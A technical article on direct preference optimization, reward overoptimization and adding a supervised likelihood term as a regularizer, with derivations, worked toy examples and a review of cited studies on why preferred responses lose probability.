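# Supervised likelihood terms as regularizers against overoptimization in preference training

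## Preference training, reference models and overoptimization

In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the language model is then trained to raise the probability of that response relative to the other. Preference training is part of post-training, which developers do after a model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he was still revising in September 2026, Lambert (2025) divides post-training into three kinds: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers; preference fine-tuning; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

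Comparisons are a noisy and limited signal of what people want, and a model trained too heavily on them can end up worse than one trained less. Developers therefore add regularizers to restrain the training. A common one is a supervised likelihood term, a second loss that raises the probability of responses the developer trusts, usually the preferred ones, while the model trains on comparisons. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) names Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models whose developers used such a term. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) interprets the term theoretically as protection against a worst-case reward model.

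### From comparisons to a reward

A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. In this role, researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.

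To turn such pairs into something a computer can optimize, most work in this field relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

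Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward one point higher gives a response a 73% chance of winning, and a reward three points higher gives it about 95%.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes none of the predicted comparisons. Preference data therefore cannot fix the absolute level of a reward, so a reward can only be judged "too high" relative to a baseline.

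Nobody observes r, so developers estimate it. They train a neural network, the reward model, to output a score for each response, and they choose its parameters by maximum likelihood, that is, so that the comparisons in the data come out as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

L_reward = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The fitted network also scores responses unlike any that annotators compared, and there its score is an extrapolation.

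### The price of leaving the reference policy

A policy that simply maximized the learned reward would drift toward whatever the reward model scores highest, sound or not. The usual objective charges for the drift. It compares the policy with a reference policy π_ref, a fixed copy of the model from before preference training, and for each prompt it asks for the π that maximizes

E_π(r(x, y)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

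E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π shifts probability to responses that are rare under π_ref. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and prevents collapse onto a handful of high-reward answers.

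This objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the logarithm of π_r(y | x) and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r maximizes the objective.

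The optimal policy thus reweights the reference probabilities according to reward. If one response scores one point higher than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. When β is 0.1, a response that the reward model overrates by one point gets the same factor of 22,000, which is why a small β makes a flawed reward dangerous.

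### Direct Preference Optimization

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute, and developers long approximated the optimum with reinforcement learning: sample responses from the model, score them, update, repeat. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by running the formula backwards. If every reward has an optimal policy, then every policy can stand for the reward that it would be optimal for, and the rearranged equation above says which reward that is. They substituted it into the Bradley-Terry loss. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the difference. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

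L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) )

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Instead, the policy and the reference model define an implied reward, β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). At the start of training the policy and reference are identical, so every implied reward is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.69. The gradient on each pair raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it weights pairs more heavily when the implied reward ranks them incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

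The gradient terms that raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected response's probability act on the same parameters, so a step can leave the chosen response less probable than before. The loss can keep falling when this happens because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios.

The original DPO recipe can include supervised learning on chosen responses as a preparatory step. The reference policy should be the model that generated the pairs. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model to maximize the likelihood of the chosen responses and use the result as π_ref. The documentation of Swift, a library for training language models, similarly recommends supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO.

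### Overoptimization

Any learned reward is a proxy for what people value, and overoptimization occurs when further optimizing the proxy lowers true quality. This is difficult to measure carefully because true quality comes from human judges, and many are needed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem with a synthetic design that later studies have copied. They treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking both scores.

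The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

- for best-of-n sampling (draw n responses, keep the one with the highest proxy score), d(a − b·d);
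- for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this form using runs with n up to 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, so the best-of-n fit was a prediction beyond the data used to choose it.

With fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one. They also varied the KL penalty, β in the objective above. This changed how far the policy moved from the reference but not its gold score at a given distance, so the effect resembled early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty limits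 the damage from a bad reward but doesn't make moving a given distance from the reference any safer, which leaves room for a different kind of regularizer.

The design is limited because the "truth" is another model, and its labels contain no human disagreement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated it in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to study how far one can safely optimize with a given amount of data. They analyze an idealized problem of picking among responses with normally distributed rewards, and find that the achievable gain grows like the square root of the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Allowing more KL divergence than that logarithm does not increase the achievable gain and risks overoptimization.

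Aouad and colleagues raised the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted that proxy slightly better when labels were noisy, so it is clearer that peak gold reward grows slowly with M than which formula it follows. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) grows by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so it is unclear how well the result applies to DPO.

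It is well established that DPO overoptimizes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarization models with DPO and two related losses, using GPT-4's judgement in place of the gold score. Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with loose KL budgets performed best after a quarter of the first epoch.

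### The combined loss

The supervised loss on a response y is its negative log-likelihood, −log π(y | x). Supervised fine-tuning minimizes exactly this, hence the labels "SFT loss" and "NLL loss" for the same quantity. Adding it to DPO gives

L = L_DPO + λ · (−log π(y* | x))

where y* is a trusted response and λ ≥ 0 is the weight of the supervised term. The responses that play the part of y* are the anchor data. Most often they are the chosen responses from the preference pairs, but they need not be. Unlike the DPO loss, the added term contains neither a rejected response nor the reference policy, so it acts on the probability of y* itself and not on a comparison.

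Values of λ from different sources are hard to compare because log π(y* | x) is a sum over tokens, while some training code averages over tokens. For a response of T tokens, a token-averaged weight of w equals λ = w/T in the formula above, so a weight of 1 on a 200-token answer is λ = 0.005. Liu and colleagues write the weight as λ = ηβ, where β is the KL coefficient and η comes from their worst-case argument.

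Some training libraries let users add the supervised likelihood term to the preference loss. Swift does this through a parameter named rpo_alpha. Hugging Face's widely used TRL library lets users combine several losses and set a weight for each. The example in its *DPO Trainer* documentation gives the supervised loss a weight of 1.0 and the DPO loss a weight of 0.8.

People who add the term make two separate claims for it. The first is that it keeps the chosen responses probable. Shi and colleagues describe this as the usual motive, since developers want to preserve the desired formatting and stop the log-probability of preferred responses from dropping. The second is that the term guards against errors in the learned reward, so that the policy does not move toward responses that score well only because the data contain little information about them. Liu and colleagues make both claims, and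 they treat the loss of probability on preferred responses as one of the harms of overoptimization.

Keeping chosen responses probable is different from making the policy resist errors in its reward. Training logs show how probable the chosen responses in the dataset remain, but testing resistance to reward errors requires a judge of true quality to assess the new responses the policy generates. Keeping the likelihood up does not guarantee better output. When Shi and colleagues trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two other preference losses, a higher likelihood of the better responses did not reliably bring a higher win rate against competing models, and sometimes went with a lower one.

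### A note on the name "RPO"

Liu and colleagues call DPO with a supervised term Regularized Preference Optimization, or RPO. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives their loss using only the abbreviation, with α in place of β. Several unrelated methods share the abbreviation. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts responses to different prompts as well as to the same one. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), which builds on earlier work at NVIDIA, fits DPO's implied reward to the numerical scores of a separate reward model. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) uses it for a method that trains on numerical rewards, and *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) uses it for a method that generates preference pairs with a sharper contrast.

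The worst confusion is with a closely related method, iterative reasoning preference optimization (Iterative RPO), which Pang and colleagues published in 2024. As Cen and colleagues note, it does add a supervised term to DPO. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* credits an iterative algorithm to "the RPO paper" and then describes its loss as related to the RPO loss of another paper. It is therefore safer to check the formula before taking a result for "RPO" as evidence about supervised terms.

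## Why preferred responses lose probability, and what a supervised term changes

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it does not prevent the probability of the chosen response from falling.

### One comparison, three responses

Suppose a model has one prompt and can give only three responses to it: a, b and c. Liu and colleagues use this case, which they take from a 2024 paper by Xu and others. The data hold a single pair, in which a beat b. Nobody compared c with anything. The true rewards are 1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c, and the reference policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Because the reference policy treats a and b alike, the DPO loss on the pair simplifies to

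log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β)

The loss here depends only on the ratio of π(b) to π(a), so it reaches its minimum of zero whenever π(b) is zero and π(a) is above zero. Policies with probabilities (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.01, 0, 0.99) for a, b and c all have the same loss. Liu and colleagues use (0.5, 0, 0.5) as their example of a DPO solution. Its average true reward is 0.5, while the reference policy's is 0.675, so a policy can fit the comparison perfectly and still be worse than the one it started from.

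Adding λ · (−log π(a)) breaks the tie. Once π(b) is zero, the combined loss is −λ log π(a), which has its only minimum at π(a) = 1 for any positive λ. The average true reward then rises to 1.

The supervised term selects a because a is in the data, and it adds no information about c. Suppose instead that c has a true reward of 2, the highest of the three, and everything else is unchanged. The reference policy now averages 0.875, the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5) averages 1.5, and the policy with the supervised term still averages 1. The data are identical in the two cases, so no training method could distinguish them. Adding the term therefore assumes that responses nobody compared are worse than the ones people preferred, an assumption called pessimism.

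Rafailov and colleagues give a starker example in their 2024 study of overoptimization. One annotator prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and y₃ never appears. The loss is lowest when y₁ and y₂ are equally likely, so the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and, in the limit, (0, 0, 1) both minimize it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that with such conflicts, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data. A supervised term on the two chosen responses (y₁ in one pair, y₂ in the other) again breaks the tie in favour of (0.5, 0.5, 0).

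Training won't necessarily reach the bad minimum. If the a, b, c model has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response, the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A gradient step on the DPO loss then raises the logit of a, lowers that of b by the same amount and leaves that of c unchanged. Repeated steps take π(a) to 1 even without a supervised term.

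A language model has no separate logit for each whole response. Its responses share parameters, so a step that makes b less likely also changes the probabilities of a and c. Rafailov and colleagues studied this effect in a small experiment with a recurrent neural network that chose one of three actions at each node of a tree. They fine-tuned the network on the preferred path from a single pair, then trained it on the preference between the two paths. Under DPO and the two related losses they tested, the probability of the paths in the pair fell, and the network put substantial probability on some paths that were not in the data.

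### When a training step lowers the chosen response

The gradients show when a chosen response loses probability. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, log π(y⁺ | x), with respect to the model's parameters, and let g⁻ be the same gradient for the rejected response. Let m be the implied reward margin, the chosen response's implied reward minus the rejected one's, so that the DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(m).

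A step of size ε on the DPO loss changes the parameters by ε · βσ(−m) · (g⁺ − g⁻). For a small step, the change in the chosen response's log-probability is the inner product of g⁺ with that vector:

Δ log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ ε · βσ(−m) · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

Everything in front of the bracket is positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. The chosen response loses probability when g⁺·g⁻ > ‖g⁺‖², or equivalently when ‖g⁻‖ · cos(angle) > ‖g⁺‖, where the angle is between the two gradients. This requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. Similar responses make the failure more likely but are not enough to cause it by themselves. Razin and colleagues have studied such pairs in detail.

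Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the same bracket for the probability itself, multiplied by an extra factor of π(y⁺ | x). They also note that if the chosen response has the longer gradient, its probability must rise.

The corresponding change for the rejected response is ε · βσ(−m) · (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²). Subtracting it from the chosen response's change leaves ε · βσ(−m) · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. A small enough step on a single pair therefore widens the gap between the two log-probabilities, so the training loss improves even when both are falling.

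Jian and colleagues claim the same guarantee for raw probabilities, but it does not hold. Suppose the gradients are the numbers 1 and 2, and the chosen and rejected responses have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Up to a common factor, the chosen response loses 0.5 and the rejected one loses 0.2. The ratio of chosen to rejected probability rises, even though the chosen response loses more probability in absolute terms.

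Now add the supervised term with weight λ. It contributes ελg⁺ to the step, and the change becomes

Δ log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ ε · [(βσ(−m) + λ)‖g⁺‖² − βσ(−m) · g⁺·g⁻]

Write ρ for g⁺·g⁻ / ‖g⁺‖², which measures how strongly a step that lowers the rejected response drags the chosen one down. DPO alone lowers the chosen response when ρ is above 1. With the supervised term, the step no longer lowers it if

λ ≥ βσ(−m) · (ρ − 1)

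The supervised term also raises the rejected response's log-probability, by ελ · g⁺·g⁻. When ρ is above 1, which is exactly when DPO lowers the chosen response's log-probability, this increase is larger than the ελ‖g⁺‖² that the supervised term adds to the chosen response. On those pairs, the supervised term therefore narrows the margin that DPO is widening, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

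### A model with a single parameter

How large λ would need to be is easiest to see in a model small enough to solve. The following worked example has no published source. It again uses the responses a, b and c, with a preferred to b. Their features are f = 1, 2 and 0, and their reference probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The model has one parameter, θ, and β is 1. The probability of each response is proportional to its reference probability times e^(θf).

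The gradient of log π(y) with respect to θ is f(y) − E[f], where E[f] is the average feature under the current policy. At the start E[f] is 0.6, so g⁺ is 0.4, g⁻ is 1.4 and ρ is 3.5, well above the threshold of 1. The implied reward margin is −βθ, and the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(βθ)). Raising the probability of *a* relative to *b* requires lowering θ, which also lowers the probability of *a* relative to *c*. Because the loss keeps falling as θ falls, DPO alone drives the probability of *c* toward 1.

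With a supervised term on a, θ comes to rest where the two pushes cancel:

βσ(βθ) = λ(1 − E[f])

Both losses are convex in θ, so there is exactly one such point. Solving for it gives these probabilities:

| λ | a (chosen) | b (rejected) | c (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 0 (DPO alone) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.17% | under 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 0.4% | 96.2% |
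| 1 | 19.0% | 16.9% | 64.1% |
| 1.25 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Very large | 22.4% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

At λ = 0.1, the chosen response's probability a still falls from 20% to 3.4%, though more slowly than without the supervised term, when it falls to zero. Even at λ = 1, a ends slightly below 20%. Keeping it at 20% takes λ = 1.25, the value the inequality above gives for the first step, 0.5 × (3.5 − 1).

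At the other end of the table, where the weight is large, the chosen response never exceeds 22.4%, and the rejected response gains far more probability. The large weight makes the model imitate a, but this model can hardly raise the probability of a without also raising that of b, so the imitation undoes the preference.

The example exaggerates the problem, because a real model has many parameters and there is usually some direction that separates a from b without moving all the probability to c. But it does show that whether the supervised term prevents the chosen response from losing probability depends on λ and the particular pair of gradients. In the earlier example, which had no shared parameters, any positive weight was enough.

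### How the balance shifts during training

On a given pair, the combined loss pushes the parameters in the direction

(βσ(−m) + λ) · g⁺ − βσ(−m) · g⁻

Liu and colleagues draw attention to what this does to the direction of the push. In plain DPO every step on a pair points along g⁺ − g⁻, and β changes only its size. The supervised term turns it toward g⁺, which no choice of β can do for a single pair. (Over a batch, β also affects how much each pair counts, so it can alter the direction of the total.)

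How far the push turns depends on how well the model has learned the pair. The preference weight βσ(−m) is β/2 at the start, when the margin is zero, and shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. The supervised weight stays at λ. With λ = ηβ, as in Liu and colleagues' theory, β drops out of the comparison, and the two weights are equal when σ(−m) = η, that is, when

m = log(1/η − 1)

Liu and colleagues set η to 0.005 in their experiments. The preference weight is then 100 times the supervised weight at the start of training, and the two become equal at an implied reward margin of about 5.3, which corresponds to 99.5% confidence in the correct ranking. If β is 0.1, reaching that margin requires the chosen response's log-ratio to the reference to be about 53 higher than the rejected one's.

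The supervised term can matter well before then, because most of the preference push on the chosen response may cancel out. The term stops the chosen response from losing probability when η ≥ σ(−m) · (ρ − 1), which is the inequality for λ written in terms of η. At the start of training, η = 0.005 is enough only if ρ is at most 1.01. At a margin of 3 it is enough for ρ up to about 1.1, and at 5.3 for ρ up to 2. So a very small term protects pairs that are only just over the threshold, and does more for the others as the model learns them. This calculation treats one pair at a time, but in a real run, steps on thousands of chosen responses with a common style or format may reinforce one another, which could make the term stronger than its weight suggests.

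Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Rethinking DPO*: because the preference weight fades and the supervised weight does not, supervised learning increasingly dominates the updates. They say this raises the risk of overfitting and pulls the model away from the reference policy. With β at 0.1 and a supervised weight of 1, settings they describe as common, the supervised push on the chosen response is at least ten times the preference push from the start.

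That figure assumes summed log-probabilities. If they are averaged over tokens instead, a supervised weight of 1 is equivalent to λ = 0.005 for the earlier 200-token example, so the preference weight, which starts at 0.05, is ten times as large. The same nominal weight can therefore let either loss dominate, depending on whether log-probabilities are summed or averaged.

Cho and colleagues also map the combined loss for a pair whose chosen response has a reference probability of 0.4 and whose rejected response has 0.1. With supervised weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the map looks like that of plain DPO, where the loss is lowest when the rejected response has zero probability, whatever the probability of the chosen response. At a weight of 1, the low-loss region moves to where the chosen response is likely. At 10, the supervised term dominates and pulls the model far from the reference probabilities.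 They conclude that the method is sensitive to the weight, which is clearly true for these probabilities.

Part of the problem comes from the logarithm, whose slope is 1/π. This slope is very large near zero, so the same change in probability affects the loss much more when it makes an unlikely rejected response less likely than when it makes a fairly likely chosen response more likely. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect in terms of logits. For a one-token answer, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − π(y). A supervised loss therefore pushes the logit up less as the answer becomes more likely. When a loss pushes a rejected answer down, the same derivative grows as the answer becomes less likely, so the push gets stronger. In DPO, the weight βσ(−m) stops this escalation because it shrinks as m grows.

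The preference loss pushes less as the margin m grows, but it may weaken only slightly when the responses are nearly identical, which Mao and colleagues say is common in mathematical data. In their example of a pair that differs only in the final answer, the model gives the correct version a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, a natural-log gap of about 2.8. If the reference policy had no preference between them and β is 0.1, the margin is 0.28 and σ(−m) has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.43. The model already strongly favors the correct answer, yet a supervised term still has to compete with a preference push almost as strong as at the start.

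How quickly a supervised term outweighs the preference loss also depends on which preference loss is used. Mao and colleagues tabulate the pair weight for several alternatives to DPO. In SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, the weight is constant until the log-probability gap reaches a set size and then drops to zero, after which only the supervised term, if there is one, acts on that pair. IPO uses a squared loss whose weight shrinks steadily to zero at a target gap and reverses beyond it, so the preference loss itself narrows a gap that exceeds the target.

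### The argument from the reference policy

The gradient condition concerns one pair at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, argue that under one common recipe the chosen responses must lose probability on average, whatever the gradients look like. Take the implied reward and average it over responses drawn from the reference policy. By the definition of KL divergence,

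E_π_ref[β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right-hand side is zero when the two policies are the same and negative whenever they differ. Any training that changes the policy therefore lowers the average log-probability of responses sampled from the reference policy.

This result does not by itself apply to the chosen responses. But the original DPO recipe has an optional first step that fits the reference policy to them. If that fit is good, the chosen responses look like samples from π_ref, so the average above is their average implied reward and has to go down.

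The average log-probability of the reference policy's samples can fall even when the model improves. Suppose the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two kinds of answer, and training moves the split to 90/10 in favour of the better one. The log-probability of the better kind rises by 0.59 and that of the other falls by 1.61, so the average over the reference policy's samples falls by 0.51.

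If we again assume that the chosen responses are distributed like samples from π_ref, the average of −log π over them equals KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. This average is lowest when π equals π_ref, so the supervised term is a second penalty for leaving the reference policy. Its KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the usual objective, which averages over the new policy's own responses. At the start of training, the model is already at the minimum, so the term's average gradient is zero. The term pulls the model back only once the preference loss has moved it away. If the reference policy was not trained on the chosen responses, the supervised term instead pulls the model toward their distribution from the first step.

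The experiments in *From $r$ to $Q^*$* fit the argument. They used Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, to summarize Reddit posts. When the run began with supervised fine-tuning, the implied rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell during DPO while the margin between them grew. Without supervised fine-tuning, the average implied reward showed little trend, and the implied reward of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

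Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, point out that the argument holds only if the reference policy exactly matches the distribution of chosen responses. In many pipelines both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, and even after supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses it isn't clear that a model would reproduce their distribution. They also note that chosen responses often lose probability even when this condition does not hold, so something else must be contributing. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) omits the condition and overstates the conclusion, reporting that DPO "inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen response".

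### Measured likelihoods

In practice, preferred responses can either lose or gain probability during preference training. Tajwar and colleagues tracked the probabilities of held-out pairs in two setups. In the first, they drew two responses per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and labelled them with a gold reward model from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training. Under DPO, both the chosen and the rejected responses lost probability. In the second, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, where the responses come from models of differing ability. The chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it.

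They attribute the difference to how distinct the responses are, given a large enough model. An UltraFeedback pair may contain a GPT-4 answer and a GPT-3.5 answer. The argument from the reference policy gives a second explanation. The AlpacaFarm pairs were sampled from the reference policy, so the average over both responses had to fall, whereas the UltraFeedback responses came from other models and their average could rise or fall.

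Supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen responses raised the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses in both set-ups, as predicted above for pairs whose gradients point the same way. It left the margin between them near zero, while DPO produced a large one.

Liu and colleagues' curves are the most direct evidence on the combined loss. They trained models based on Mistral and Google's Gemma, both with about 7 billion parameters, and found that at η = 0.005 the log-probability of chosen responses was notably higher with the supervised term than with DPO alone. On their poster, the plot for the Gemma model covers two epochs and a range of roughly −440 to −360. These values are summed over a whole response, so a drop of 40 on a 400-token response averages 0.1 per token, or about 10% less probability for each token.

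Liu and colleagues describe a substantial fall in the probability of the chosen responses in their Mistral run, which used UltraFeedback and a reference model fine-tuned on UltraChat conversations. Tajwar and colleagues saw that probability rise under DPO in nearly the same set-up. The pairs came from the same dataset, so how distinct they are can't explain the difference, but β, learning rate or length of training might. A likelihood curve from one run is therefore weak evidence about what DPO does in general, even for a given model and dataset.

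More recently, Jian and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with DPO and computed the bracketed term ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ during training. The term started positive and later turned negative. Correspondingly, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose slowly and then fell, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout. The sign may have changed because a response's gradient tends to grow as the response becomes less likely, so a rejected response that DPO has already made unlikely lowers the chosen one's probability more strongly. A supervised term that looks unnecessary early in such a run might be needed later.

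A falling likelihood is not necessarily harmful. Rafailov and colleagues plotted GPT-4-judged win rates against the fall in the chosen responses' implied reward on held-out data. Win rates rose as the likelihood fell, then dropped past a certain point. They concluded that some fall may even be necessary for improvement. Shi and colleagues also found that higher likelihood need not mean better output. Both findings suggest that a supervised term strong enough to prevent any fall would also prevent some of the gain.

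Tajwar and colleagues tested something close to the case in which c is the best response, using tasks with a known reward based on length. In one task, the best responses were very short, which the reference policy rarely produced, and DPO clearly beat supervised training on the chosen responses. In another, the best responses had the average length in the data, and the two methods did about equally well. These results confirm that imitation is a handicap when the reference policy seldom gives the best responses, but they don't show how much a modest supervised term would hurt performance, because the two losses were never combined.

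### Where the lost probability goes

If the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it. In 2025, Ren and Sutherland described a "squeezing effect", in which a training step that lowers one response's probability moves that probability mainly to whatever was already most likely under the model. Jian and colleagues present a theorem along these lines, showing that the probability a chosen response loses goes mainly to the model's most probable output.

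This is too strong as a general statement. For example, the one-parameter model can be extended to four responses with features 1, 2, 0.5 and −10 and probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, with the first response chosen and the second rejected. A DPO step then lowers the probabilities of the first three responses, including the most probable one, and raises only that of the rare fourth response.

Their experiment shows the tendency in a real model, though. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from the small Qwen model and built a training set from the five most probable correct answers and five incorrect ones. They left out the model's most probable output, which was not a preferred answer. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, but it also raised the probability of the omitted output. Probability can therefore shift to responses outside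 the data even when the likelihood of the chosen responses rises, so a supervised term judged only by that likelihood could look more successful than it is.

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) question whether the squeezing account, which describes a single step, holds over a whole run. They split DPO's gradient into the part that raises the probability of chosen responses and the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. At each checkpoint, they measure whether each part moves the model toward or away from the answers it gives at the end of training.

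With Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback, and on prompts like those in training, the push on chosen responses mostly determined where the model ended up, and the push against rejected ones had no clear effect. On a different set of helpfulness prompts, the push on chosen responses contributed most early in training. Later, the push against rejected responses moved the model toward its final answers, while the push on chosen responses moved it away from them. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar switch.

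Wang and colleagues see the late phase as a possible source of DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar prompts, but caution that the switch is neither good nor bad in itself. A supervised term adds to the chosen part and keeps its weight after the preference weight has faded, so it would probably counteract the late movement on unfamiliar prompts. This would reduce generalization if the movement is useful, but it is the intended effect if the model is drifting toward responses that nobody has checked.

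## Deriving the supervised loss from a worst-case reward model

Adding the supervised term amounts to assuming that responses nobody compared are worse than the ones people preferred. Liu and colleagues derive this assumption from an objective that has no supervised term. The objective's solution is the policy that does best under the reward model least favorable to it, and a few lines of algebra turn the objective into DPO plus a supervised loss with weight ηβ.

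### The maximin objective

Liu and colleagues score each candidate policy more harshly than ordinary preference training does. For a given π, they look for the reward model r that minimizes

F(π, r) = η · ( E_π[r(x, y)] − E_base[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L_reward(r)

They then choose the policy for which this minimum is highest:

π̂ = the policy that maximizes min_r F(π, r)

E_base is the average over responses from a baseline policy π_base, which in their experiments is the distribution of the chosen responses. L_reward is the reward-model loss defined earlier, averaged over the preference data, and it measures how badly r fits the comparisons. All the averages also run over prompts.

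A reward model that minimizes F has to make π look no better than the baseline while still fitting the comparisons, and η sets how much misfit is acceptable in exchange for a lower value. As η approaches zero, choosing r reduces to ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting. The KL penalty does not contain r, so it does not affect which reward is worst for a given policy, but it matters in later steps.

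How much freedom the minimization has depends on the data. Take the three responses a, b and c again, and suppose that annotators compared a with b many times, a won 75% of the comparisons, and nobody compared c. Setting the derivative of F with respect to r(b) to zero gives

σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 0.75 + η · (π(b) − π_base(b))

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the worst-case reward model predicts a win rate for a that is within η of the observed one. Liu and colleagues use η = 0.005, which limits the difference to at most half a percentage point.

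For c, the derivative is η · π(c), and no comparison term offsets it. If the policy gives c any probability, the minimum is at the lowest r(c) that the class of reward models allows. Any positive η is enough, just as any positive λ was in the earlier example without shared parameters. In a neural reward model, r(c) shares parameters with r(a) and r(b), so lowering it usually increases the misfit somewhat.

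### Why the objective subtracts a baseline

Comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the rewards. If F had no baseline, subtracting 100 from every reward would lower F by 100η for any policy without changing the misfit, and the minimum over r would mostly reflect how low the class of reward models lets rewards go. When F contains the gap between the policy's average reward and the baseline's, the shift cancels.

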